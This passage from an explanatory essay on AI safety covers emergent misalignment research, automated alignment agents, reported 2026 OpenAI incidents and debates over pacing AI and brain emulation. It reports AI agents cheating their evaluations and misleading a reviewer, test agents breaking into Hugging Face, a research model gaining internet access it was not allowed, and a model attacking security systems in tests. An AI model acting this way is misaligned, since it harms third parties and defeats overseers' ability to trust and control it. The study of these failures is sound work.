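Experiments show that training a language model on one subject can change its behaviour on others. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code or other risky material could make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The same paper describes the effect in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. None of the model's answers counted as misaligned before it was fine-tuned on risky financial material, but 40.7 percent did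 afterwards.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods, even when the training changes only a tiny add-on to the network. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Measuring the effect requires careful controls, because ordinary safety tests record how a model behaves at one moment and can't separate misbehaviour that the fine-tuning caused from misbehaviour that was already there. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares each harmful fine-tuning with a matched harmless one and also measures whether the model has become less capable.

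These results support the pessimists' claim that a model can score well on a narrow task and behave badly elsewhere, but they also suggest that the bad behaviour follows a pattern. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether different training schedules could produce a better-behaved model from the same narrow data. They found no strong example of a model that behaved better overall while fitting the data equally well. They could also use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Training seems to return to similar rules among all those that fit the data. If that holds more generally, developers could learn from one failure how to prevent others.

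### Reading and changing a network's internal states

If a network's goals left a recognisable trace in its internal activity, developers could look for them directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. The strongest evidence that this can work comes from emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of directions in the model's activity that existed before the fine-tuning and are related to the character the model adopts. The activity at one point in the network is a long list of numbers, $h$. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, then

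$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

removes those directions and leaves everything else. If $h$ were (3, 4) and the unwanted direction were (1, 0), for example, the result would be (0, 4).

The directions were removed throughout fine-tuning, so the model had to learn the narrow task without them. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time. Removing the directions reduced this to zero and made the answers more coherent, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate almost unchanged at 27.5 percent. Adding the directions to the activity of an untouched model made it misbehave. This is unusually good evidence that the directions cause the misalignment, because the experiment tested both removing and adding them.

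The test questions fell into 83 groups, and if the groups are independent, a result of zero is consistent with up to about 3.5 percent of similar groups producing a misaligned answer, at the 95 percent confidence level. A larger limitation is that the researchers could induce the misalignment and then study it, whereas developers who have never seen a network act on a hidden goal may not know which directions to look for.

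Correcting a model after it has become misaligned works less well. *Activation Steering* tested this by adding a direction associated with honesty to a misaligned Llama model's activity as it answered. One version of the method raised the model's score on an honesty test from 46.2 percent to 79.4 percent, above the original model's 56.3 percent. But 24.2 percent of its answers were still misaligned. Greater honesty doesn't guarantee good intentions, since a model can sincerely give harmful advice.

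Developers can inspect any network in these ways, however they produced it. So far they can detect and alter a few known traits, but they are far from being able to list all of a network's goals.

### Automatic repair of known faults

AI systems can now do some of the work of correcting other AI systems. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an automated agent that reduced several faults in language models, including political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger study, in which teams of five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults, including deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's safeguards). The agents read the research literature,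 proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, using small models with between 2 and 7 billion connection strengths.

The scoring was designed with the pessimists' problem in mind. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise all of them at once. For a test whose maximum is 1, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves is

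$$c = \frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that scores 0.8 on two tests and 0 on a third gets 0 overall, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.53. The researchers also hid another test from the agents and rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. Models trained with their top-scoring methods also did better than the untrained models on every hidden test. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly succeeded in Petri, a tool that simulates long, adversarial conversations. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over. Much as in the food experiment, this shows that varied tests can rule out at least some wrong rules.

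The agents also did better than people on all seven faults for which 28 experienced researchers submitted ideas. The best automated method beat the best human one after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the people 20 percent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

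The monitoring system found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of the tests into the training data or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the final methods came from these attempts. But Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the cheating, so it may have missed tricks that the agents also failed to recognise as cheating.

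In a separate trial, a somewhat less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on a Petri test of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for using today's models to correct their successors, but the result is less impressive than it looks because Sonnet 5 was working to improve scores on that same test.

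Faster repairs give people more chances to correct a system, but the gain is small when faults take a long time to detect. Suppose people have 240 days before a system's influence becomes irreversible, and each fault takes 60 days to detect and 14 to diagnose and repair. They have time for just over three rounds of correction. If automated researchers cut the 14 days to two, they have time for just under four. The benefit is much larger for faults that developers can already measure, since detection then takes almost no time. All ten faults in the study were of that kind. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents cannot work on faults for which no test exists, and that some faults may appear only after days of independent work, which would make every trial slower.

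### Human values learned from text

An emulation starts with one person's values, while a language model learns about values from text by millions of people. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that no genome contains a dog's concept of what its owner would want, or the concept of leaving more descendants, which people took thousands of years to work out. A modern language model can explain both ideas, so developers can train a network towards concepts it already has, such as honesty or human welfare, which natural selection could never do.

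But a model trained only to predict text can continue a villain's speech as readily as a saint's, because both occur in the text. Further training then makes some characters much more likely than others. For example, the same essay describes models that have learned to recognise when a distressed user holds an irrational belief and to question it gently. Other models encourage the user's delusions, which the essay attributes to training that also rewards them for being enjoyable to talk to. Such a model may understand human welfare well and still do harm, because its developers rewarded something else.

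Emergent misalignment shows how easily the balance between characters can shift. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples of bad financial advice can be enough to change its character. The directions responsible were already in the model before the fine-tuning, so they probably came from its earlier training, which is mostly on text. If so, a model picks up our vices as well as our values from human writing. An emulation has vices too, but they are those of one person, whom other people have known for years, and reading the same examples can't turn it into someone else.

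Training on text therefore weakens the case for emulation without removing it. An emulation's values would still have the advantage of already governing its behaviour, and they should be fairly stable, since people don't usually change character abruptly. However, that stability depends on reproducing the brain's learning rules accurately. An emulation that learned in a slightly inhuman way might change as suddenly as a language model does when it is fine-tuned.

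## What the pace of development does for safety

All these ways of correcting an artificial mind take time, which is why many people who worry about AI want its development to go more slowly. But the pace of development can mean five different things:

- the arrival date, when a new kind of mind first works
- the length of the transition that follows
- the running speed, or how much thinking one copy does in an hour
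- the lead, or how far the front-running project is ahead of its nearest rival
- the correction time, or how long people take to find, diagnose and repair a fault

A change that makes one aspect of the pace safer can make another more dangerous. An early arrival can lead to a longer transition, which is why Eckersley and Sandberg want emulation to come while computers are still slow. A mind that runs fast shows its faults sooner, but it also does more before anyone can step in. If overseers take half an hour to respond to an alarm, a mind running at 50 times human speed does 25 hours' worth of work before they respond. Automated researchers can shorten the time it takes to correct faults, but the same skills let them speed up AI research in general, which shortens the transition.

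How much a lead is worth depends on the length of the transition. If two projects grow at the same rate and their influence doubles every $d$ months, a lead of $L$ months makes the leader more influential by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

A project with a one-year lead has about 4,000 times its rival's influence if influence doubles every month, but only 1.4 times as much if it doubles every two years.

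### When slower is safer

The main argument for a long transition is that many of the steps in correcting mistakes can't be hurried. Legislatures, courts and treaty negotiations work at much the same speed however fast AI improves. A long transition also lets people learn from small accidents before the systems can cause large ones.

One objection is that slow growth encourages competition. When the leader is ahead by a factor of only 1.4, the rival can realistically hope to overtake it, and both may neglect safety to stay in the race. But slow growth also means that a project loses less ground by being cautious. If influence doubles every two years, a project that pauses for three months lets its rival gain about 9 percent on it. If influence doubles every month, the same pause lets the rival gain by a factor of eight. The objection is therefore strongest when a single careful project would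 otherwise have had a long lead. It is weak when several projects are already close together, because in a fast transition any of them that stopped to fix a fault would fall far behind.

Delay can also build up a hardware overhang. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause in AI development. Lifting the pause might then set off explosive advances in a world with no experience of living with weaker systems. The effect grows with the length of the pause. At Epoch AI's recent rate of 49 percent a year, the same budget would buy about seven times as much computing power after five years, but only 5 percent more after six weeks. An overhang is therefore a serious objection to long pauses that do not restrict chipmakers, but matters little for short ones.

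Other dangers, such as engineered diseases, continue while AGI is delayed. *Superintelligence 27* explains that Bostrom's 2014 book separates state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from step risks, which come with a single change such as building AGI. If the state risk is 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the step risk by more than that. Bostrom judged the state risks to be comparatively low.

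Grace records a reader's objection that state risks may be greater than assumed. Astronomers can detect about 10<sup>22</sup> stars but have seen no alien civilisations, so some step between the birth of a star and a civilisation that spreads through space must be very unlikely. A hostile AI that spread through space would be as visible as its makers, so AI probably isn't what stops them. The reader argues that if the unlikely step is still ahead of us, we should worry more about dangers that come before AI. But this is weak evidence about state risks, because the unlikely step may be in the past, for example the origin of life.

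### The cost to people alive now

Bostrom's 2026 paper concentrates on people who will die while waiting for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether and when to have a risky operation.

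His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. Successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it immediately would kill everyone with probability $x$, the launch increases life expectancy as long as

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This is true for any $x$ below about 97 percent. The figure is so high because the model counts only the years that existing people can expect to live.

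Even on this view, waiting makes sense if safety research is reducing $x$ quickly enough. A person with 40 years left on average has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any one year. If the risk from launching is 20 percent now, someone alive today has an 80 percent chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits. If a year's wait cuts the risk to 15 percent, that chance rises to $0.975 \times 0.85$, or 83 percent. If it cuts the risk only to 19 percent, the chance falls to 79 percent, so waiting is a mistake. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually a few years at most. The delay is short when safety research is very fast, because little waiting is needed, and when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

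Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI first works, when researchers can experiment on the real system. He allows for a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then a long slowdown. In his models, the best strategy is therefore often to reach AGI quickly and pause before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A much longer wait could be best if doctors found a way to slow ageing without AGI. He suggests that waiting 50 years might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years.

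He also models safety tests, assuming that a system with probability $r$ of causing a catastrophe fails each test with probability $r$. If $r$ stayed the same from test to test, a system with a 10 percent risk would pass five in a row 59 percent of the time, one with a 20 percent risk would do so 33 percent of the time, and one with an 80 percent risk almost never would. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems but are poor at distinguishing a moderate risk from a smaller one. They also help only if the people in charge of the release are willing to delay it after bad results.

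Bostrom notes in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he has left out the perspective of someone who mainly wants to minimise the risk of human extinction. This is a large omission, because if future generations count, extinction is far worse than a few decades of delay, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays could then be justified. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects on his own behalf as well as that of future generations, because at 58 he fears that AI may kill him before he turns 65.

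Bostrom's advice also depends on someone being able to pause at the right moment. A project that has raced to AGI and leads by two months can't safely spend a year on the final step unless its rivals stop too.

### How fast trained networks are improving

Researchers often measure the progress of trained networks with a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in May 2026, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

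METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons for software tasks in general. AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80 percent horizon of the best models has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months if it includes Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. AISI's own estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. At the February rate, the horizon would take just under two years to grow from 16 minutes to eight and a half hours. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted, though AISI doesn't know whether this is the start of a faster trend.

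The newest models are close to the limit of what these tests can measure. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI restricts how much text a model can read and write on each task. AISI does this to keep the results comparable over time. Without the restriction, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI warns that its results don't show how well models would do against defended real-world systems.

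### The 2026 incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for skill at cyberattacks broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face dated the attack to 9 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). It announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it had been affected too. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI started investigating a break-in to its own systems on 19 July and realised the next day that its agents had also attacked Hugging Face.

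OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model on rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until smaller runs had provided more evidence that its models were well behaved and its safeguards worked. It also expanded its automatic monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is a false alarm. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, though some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

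From the end of the attack to that restart took 46 days. OpenAI needed seven days to trace the attack to its own agents and another 39 to diagnose the problem, make repairs and restart. If METR's horizon doubles every four months, or about 120 days, the number of such rounds that fit into one doubling is

$$\frac{120}{46} \approx 2.6$$

This is slower than optimists might hope. In eight months, developers could complete 17 two-week rounds but only five 46-day rounds.

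The calculation is only an illustration, partly because the start and end of the round are both debatable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that the round could have started much earlier. It could also have ended earlier, since OpenAI resumed some training after two weeks. A single incident is also weak evidence of how long the next one will take.

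Influence also need not double when the time horizon does, because the horizon measures only how well models do at certain tasks. If the two did double together, and influence had to double ten times to pass the point of no return, there would be time for 26 rounds before that point. But a model kept in its developer's laboratory could become twice as capable without gaining any influence, and a model's influence could grow with no change in its capability if a million firms started using it.

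A restart also doesn't prove that a repair has worked. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet, which it was not supposed to have. OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments, and that they found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. About 11 rounds of this length would fit into a doubling, but the speed of this round is hard to interpret. OpenAI may have been quick because the earlier repairs had given it better monitoring and controls, or because the incident was smaller.

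According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

Most of the repairs made it harder for a model to do damage. Separately, there is some evidence that the models' own behaviour has improved. OpenAI built a test, based on the July attack, of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. With the usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while its successor, Astra, never did. But the company notes that these figures describe test conditions, not normal use, and good behaviour in one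 model doesn't guarantee it in the next.

OpenAI says that it can't assume safety research will keep pace with its models' abilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. If so, detection could take longer in each round while the systems improve faster.

### Calls to pace the frontier

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies admit independent evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress with one another and support cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) describes such agreement between the major companies as rare, but adds that other forces are still pushing for acceleration.

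Amodei announced a delay at his own company, Anthropic, on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the company wanted stronger safeguards before it trained a more capable model, and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Six weeks is about a third of a doubling at METR's recent rate, but the delay probably slows progress by less than that, because Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing.

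In the same essay, Amodei set out five principles for an American law, because he thinks voluntary measures can't make every company comply. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the other two as pacing the frontier and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better AI systems.

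These measures would affect different kinds of pace. Postponing one training run would delay one model. Embedded evaluators could shorten the correction time by finding faults that a company had missed or preferred to ignore. The speed limit could lengthen the transition the most, because AI systems that improve one another could make each doubling faster than the one before. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied within hours, proposing instead flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. That would restrict what the systems can do, however quickly they reach the limit.

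Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out very well if everyone does their job. The complaint matters because pacing only gains time, and six extra weeks achieve little if nobody knows how to make the next model safe. The proposals may also be self-interested. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days before the second essay, and it can afford auditors and compliance staff more easily than a small rival can. This is a good reason to examine the details of the proposed law, but it doesn't show that the proposals are wrong.

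Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Rules might produce paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the real dangers. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries, or into secret military projects if the rules exempted national security. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. Enforcing a strict pause might require surveillance that pushed the world towards totalitarianism.

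Some of these objections apply to six-week delays, and others apply only to a worldwide ban. A company can postpone its own training run without a surveillance state, but it can't stop others from going ahead. A national law can bind every company in the country, but developers elsewhere may ignore it. Only an international agreement could cover every developer, and it would need inspections good enough to detect violations.

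The cost of early emulations would slow their spread even without such an agreement. With trained networks, people have to impose the limit themselves and keep to it even when a rival seems to be catching up.

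## Copying, selection and more advanced AI after the first emulations

Even if the first emulations arrived slowly and behaved well, the world they created might not last. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presents joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argues that emulation "is not a stable state". She describes four conditions that could last: human extinction, totalitarianism, an intelligence explosion that people control, and one that they don't. An intelligence explosion is a very fast rise in AI's abilities caused by AI improving itself. Today's world will probably end in one of these four conditions, and so would a world of emulations. Emulation therefore improves safety if it makes a good outcome more likely, and Salamon thinks it probably does.

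The simplest reason to expect instability is that emulated researchers could do any research that people can do. If people can design an AGI, emulated people can too, and sooner if they think faster. Emulations would remain the most capable minds only if everyone permanently stopped this research. They could also change a great deal before anyone built an AGI, because their owners would have reasons to alter them and to run some copies rather than others.

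### Altering minds by trial and selection

Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that nobody can safely change one part of it. An emulation would therefore be hard to redesign, but its owner could improve it without understanding it, as evolution did with brains.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how an owner could improve an emulation through copying and selection. The owner would make thousands or millions of copies and give each a different education, or alter its software to imitate the effects of a drug, an operation or a genetic change. The owner would then test the copies, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Most changes to the software would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but the owner needs only one copy that works better, because duplicates of it can then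 run on every available computer.

This brings back the problem of controlling evolved networks, since selection by score leaves the winner's goals uncertain. Suppose each alteration shifts an emulation's ability and its ruthlessness at random, and the two shifts have a slight correlation, $\rho$, of 0.1. The best of 1,000 copies will on average score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for ability. The expected change in its ruthlessness, in standard deviations of the effect of one alteration, is

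$$\rho \times 3.2 = 0.32$$

After ten generations, the expected increase in ruthlessness is 3.2, even though nobody selected for it. With no correlation, the expected change would be zero, but each winner's character would still change at random. Over ten generations, these changes would typically add up to about $\sqrt{10}$, which is also 3.2, in either direction. The owner could reject any copy that acted ruthlessly in a test, but the survivors would include copies that hid their ruthlessness.

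One advantage of emulation over evolving a network from scratch is that it starts from a person with human values. A few generations might produce someone a little cleverer with most of those values intact. The owner could then stop and ask the improved emulations to work on AI safety. Long gaps between generations would also help, because each new group could study the effects of the last changes before approving more. If the values eroded, they might erode only in part, and the result could be a world much worse than people hoped for but better than extinction. It could also be worse than extinction, because people are capable of cruelty.

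Emulated overseers would be able to follow such experiments more easily than biological overseers. The only way to tell whether an altered mind is a better scientist is to let it do some science. If a test requires a month of experience, a mind running at five times human speed finishes it in six days. An emulated overseer running at the same speed would have the full month to watch the test, but a biological overseer would have only six days.

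However, stopping early works only if everyone who can modify emulations stops. A rival that ran ten more generations would have cleverer workers. Strict regulation or a monopoly would make restraint easier, but also give a few people a great deal of power. The emulations that took part might be poor judges of when to stop, because anyone horrified by the thought of thousands of damaged copies would not have volunteered as a template.

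*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations that study risks to humanity, worried about emulations that are highly capable but not quite human. He suggested that if an emulation could gain an advantage by giving up part of its humanity, emulation might set off a rapid transition without any AGI. Another speaker, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, called emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and expected engineered AI to do better. If Goertzel is right, engineered AI would soon overtake modified emulations, and building it would be more dangerous than modifying emulations.

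Robin Hanson expects less change. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulations, or "ems", he assumes that brains are too complex for anyone to reorganise usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks. He thinks ems are unlikely to completely lose any major human capacity, but may well lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenting. A weaker interest in parenting sounds much less alarming than an alien mind, but it would show that tweaks can change what someone cares about without affecting their skills, so a test of skill would not reveal the change.

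### Groups whose members accept deletion

Copying could change who holds power even if nobody altered any minds. Shulman predicts the rise of superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Bees, ants and the cells of a body come close to this.

A group of emulations is more productive if its members accept deletion. The group saves a copy of a worker at her most alert, starts a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and deletes that copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for work that takes less than an hour. A self-interested emulation would rather escape than cooperate with this.

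An emulation could be willing to accept deletion without being mad or enslaved. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives may see deleting a day-old copy as no worse than forgetting a day. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death.

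Competition could then spread this attitude. Suppose a computer that runs one emulation rents for $10 an hour, and emulations have become so numerous that wages have also fallen to $10. If a superorganism's members do 10 percent more work an hour, they can pay $11. As the group expands, it bids the rent up to $11, and emulations that earn $10 can no longer afford to run, even if no law favours the superorganism and nobody attacks its rivals.

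War might favour superorganisms even more strongly. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90 percent of its own population in the retaliation. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism might regard it as routine because it can replace its members with copies. Recovering from a 90 percent loss takes about 3.3 doublings, so a population that doubled every month would be back to its old size in a little over three months.

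Superorganisms could keep their values fixed by replacing each member with a fresh copy of a tested original after a short period of work. A government could staff its army, police and civil service this way, with a loyal copy to watch each resident. Shulman notes that such a force could prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal constitution, but could also make a tyranny permanent. Two governments that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams from copies of both sides' officials. Resetting the inspectors regularly would keep them from passing on military secrets. He concludes that emulation makes it easier for a single power to govern the world, which increases the danger of rule by someone with bad values but reduces the danger of uncontrolled competition.

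Hanson disputes much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He observes that evolution and human organisations achieve strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Copies that adapt to different jobs will diverge, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind, so a clan that keeps resetting everyone to the same original gives up a lot of innovation. Hanson also thinks that property rights and contracts would provide most of the same benefits. An emulation could agree before its creation to stop running when it could no longer pay, much as farmers have long accepted that they may starve if their land yields too little.

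These objections are strong against a superorganism that fills the whole economy, but weaker against one that controls only an army or a police force, because soldiers and guards need to be reliable more than inventive. Such a clan could take power while remaining a small part of the population.

Copies of a trained network could also form a superorganism. In an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applies the argument to intelligent programs in general. Copies of a network begin with identical connection strengths, and developers already start and stop them freely. The possibility of superorganisms is therefore a reason to worry about emulation, but not to prefer trained networks.

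### What competition might do to human values

Emulations need not be unhappy on wages that barely cover the cost of a computer, since they could live in comfortable virtual surroundings. The worry is which people, and which parts of people, would remain. Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, cited by Shulman, warns that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future. According to Salamon, the essay describes a world in which engineers can produce job skills without the other mental features that normally accompany them. If a sense of humour uses computing power but doesn't make a tax accountant better at the job, an accountant without one will be cheaper.

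Hanson starts from similar competition but reaches a more cheerful conclusion. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) illustrates the basic mechanism with a company that needs a thousand programmers. Instead of hiring a thousand people, it can copy one very able and hard-working programmer a thousand times. In the *Introduction* to the book, Hanson predicts that most ems will be copies of about a thousand people, each as exceptional as an Olympic medallist or a head of state. He expects them to work at least half their waking hours for wages close to subsistence, but he also expects that they will love their jobs and that most will think it is good to be an em.

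In Hanson's scenario, ems still have human values, but not those typical of rich countries today. He expects poverty to move ems back towards the values of farming societies, with more respect for honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work, and less interest in leisure and variety. He thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible, because leaders could run faster than their subjects and give sensitive jobs to temporary copies. Clans would be legally responsible for their members' actions, which would give members a reason to keep one another honest.

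The disagreement between Bostrom and Hanson depends mostly on whether engineers can separate the useful parts of a mind from the rest. If curiosity and play make someone a better engineer, and nobody can create an equally good engineer without them, competition preserves them. As long as brains resist reorganisation, as Hanson assumes, the worst of Bostrom's scenario cannot happen. Selection among whole people would still narrow the range of human character, since copies of a thousand ambitious workaholics would replace eight billion people of every sort.

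Biological people would have little say in this. Hanson expects them to live comfortably on their investments, protected by the same laws that protect retired ems. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls this too optimistic, because much cleverer minds should be able to find a way to take the humans' income. It adds that the emulations might not be conscious, in which case a thriving economy could contain nobody who enjoyed it. Hanson's case for safety depends on institutions surviving extraordinary change. In his scenario, the economy doubles about every month and the era lasts only a year or two. If influence grew at the same rate, people might not have time for even one round of correction that took a year.

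It is uncertain how much weight Hanson's details deserve. The Slate Star Codex review quotes his estimate that his analysis will usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions are right, and at least 10 percent once he allows for the chance that they are wrong. The review also criticises him for often assuming that competition will make people adopt the most efficient arrangement. Similar reasoning led an engineer in 1900 to predict, wrongly, that English would drop the letters C, X and Q.

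Shulman advises shaping the character of early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation, so that any groups they later form start closer to ordinary human values. This would help most if one trustworthy group then stayed ahead. If many clans were competing at subsistence wages, the kindest clans would survive only if their kindness didn't make them less competitive.

### Four thousand years of safety research

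The strongest argument for an emulation stage is that emulated people could use it to prepare for AGI. Salamon's example is the atomic bomb, which the United States built four years before any other country. If a project had a similar lead in emulation and could run researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design a safe AGI before the nearest rival had an emulation. They would have no reason to skip precautions to stay ahead.

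She adds that the researchers could work in a tightly controlled organisation. Its managers could test, restart and retest each emulation, then give it a narrow role that suited it. This could make the organisation more predictable than any of its members. She compares this to a dystopian prison design and accepts that moral objections might prevent it.

Faster overseers would also find AI less overwhelming. To an emulation running a thousand times faster than people, an AI that thinks equally fast would seem to think at normal speed. Salamon mentions "Moore's Law of Mad Science", Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months as computers improve. Emulations speed up along with their computers, so to them the computers would not seem to get faster. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom likewise expects the transition to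 AI to be less explosive if emulations are already numerous and fast. He also thinks an AI is probably easier to control when its controllers' minds are closer to its own.

But 4,000 years of experience would not produce 4,000 years of progress. Some AI research consists of training a network and waiting for the result, and a training run takes just as long however fast the researchers think. Let $q$ be the share of a human team's time that goes on such waiting, and $s$ the speed of the emulations. Their research then goes faster by a factor of

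$$\frac{1}{q+\frac{1-q}{s}}$$

The table assumes that waiting takes up a tenth of a human team's time.

| Speed compared with a person | Experience during a four-year lead | Progress, in years of work by a human team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 5 | 20 years | 14 years |
| 100 | 400 years | 37 years |
| 1,000 | 4,000 years | 40 years |

Forty years would still be very valuable, but a thousandfold speedup yields less than three times as much progress as a fivefold one. The faster team would gain more on problems it could solve by thought alone, but it is doubtful that AI safety consists mainly of such problems. The work on trained networks described earlier relied heavily on experiments, and a one-day experiment would seem to the faster team to take almost three years.

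Another difficulty is that, according to Hanson, minds become inflexible with experience, so ems would have to retire within a few subjective centuries. If each career lasted 200 years, a 4,000-year project would need 20 generations of researchers, and no human institution has kept to one purpose for that long. Fresh copies of the original researchers would have the original values, but each would have to study its predecessors' work before adding to it.

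The lead might also be shorter. Hanson earlier guessed that the leading project would be no more than about a year ahead, which would cut every figure in the table to a quarter. The researchers who could make AGI safe could also build it, so their employers would have to go without its profits and military uses for the whole period. A project with a long lead would be under less pressure from rivals, but it would still contain ambitious people.

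### Two dangerous transitions

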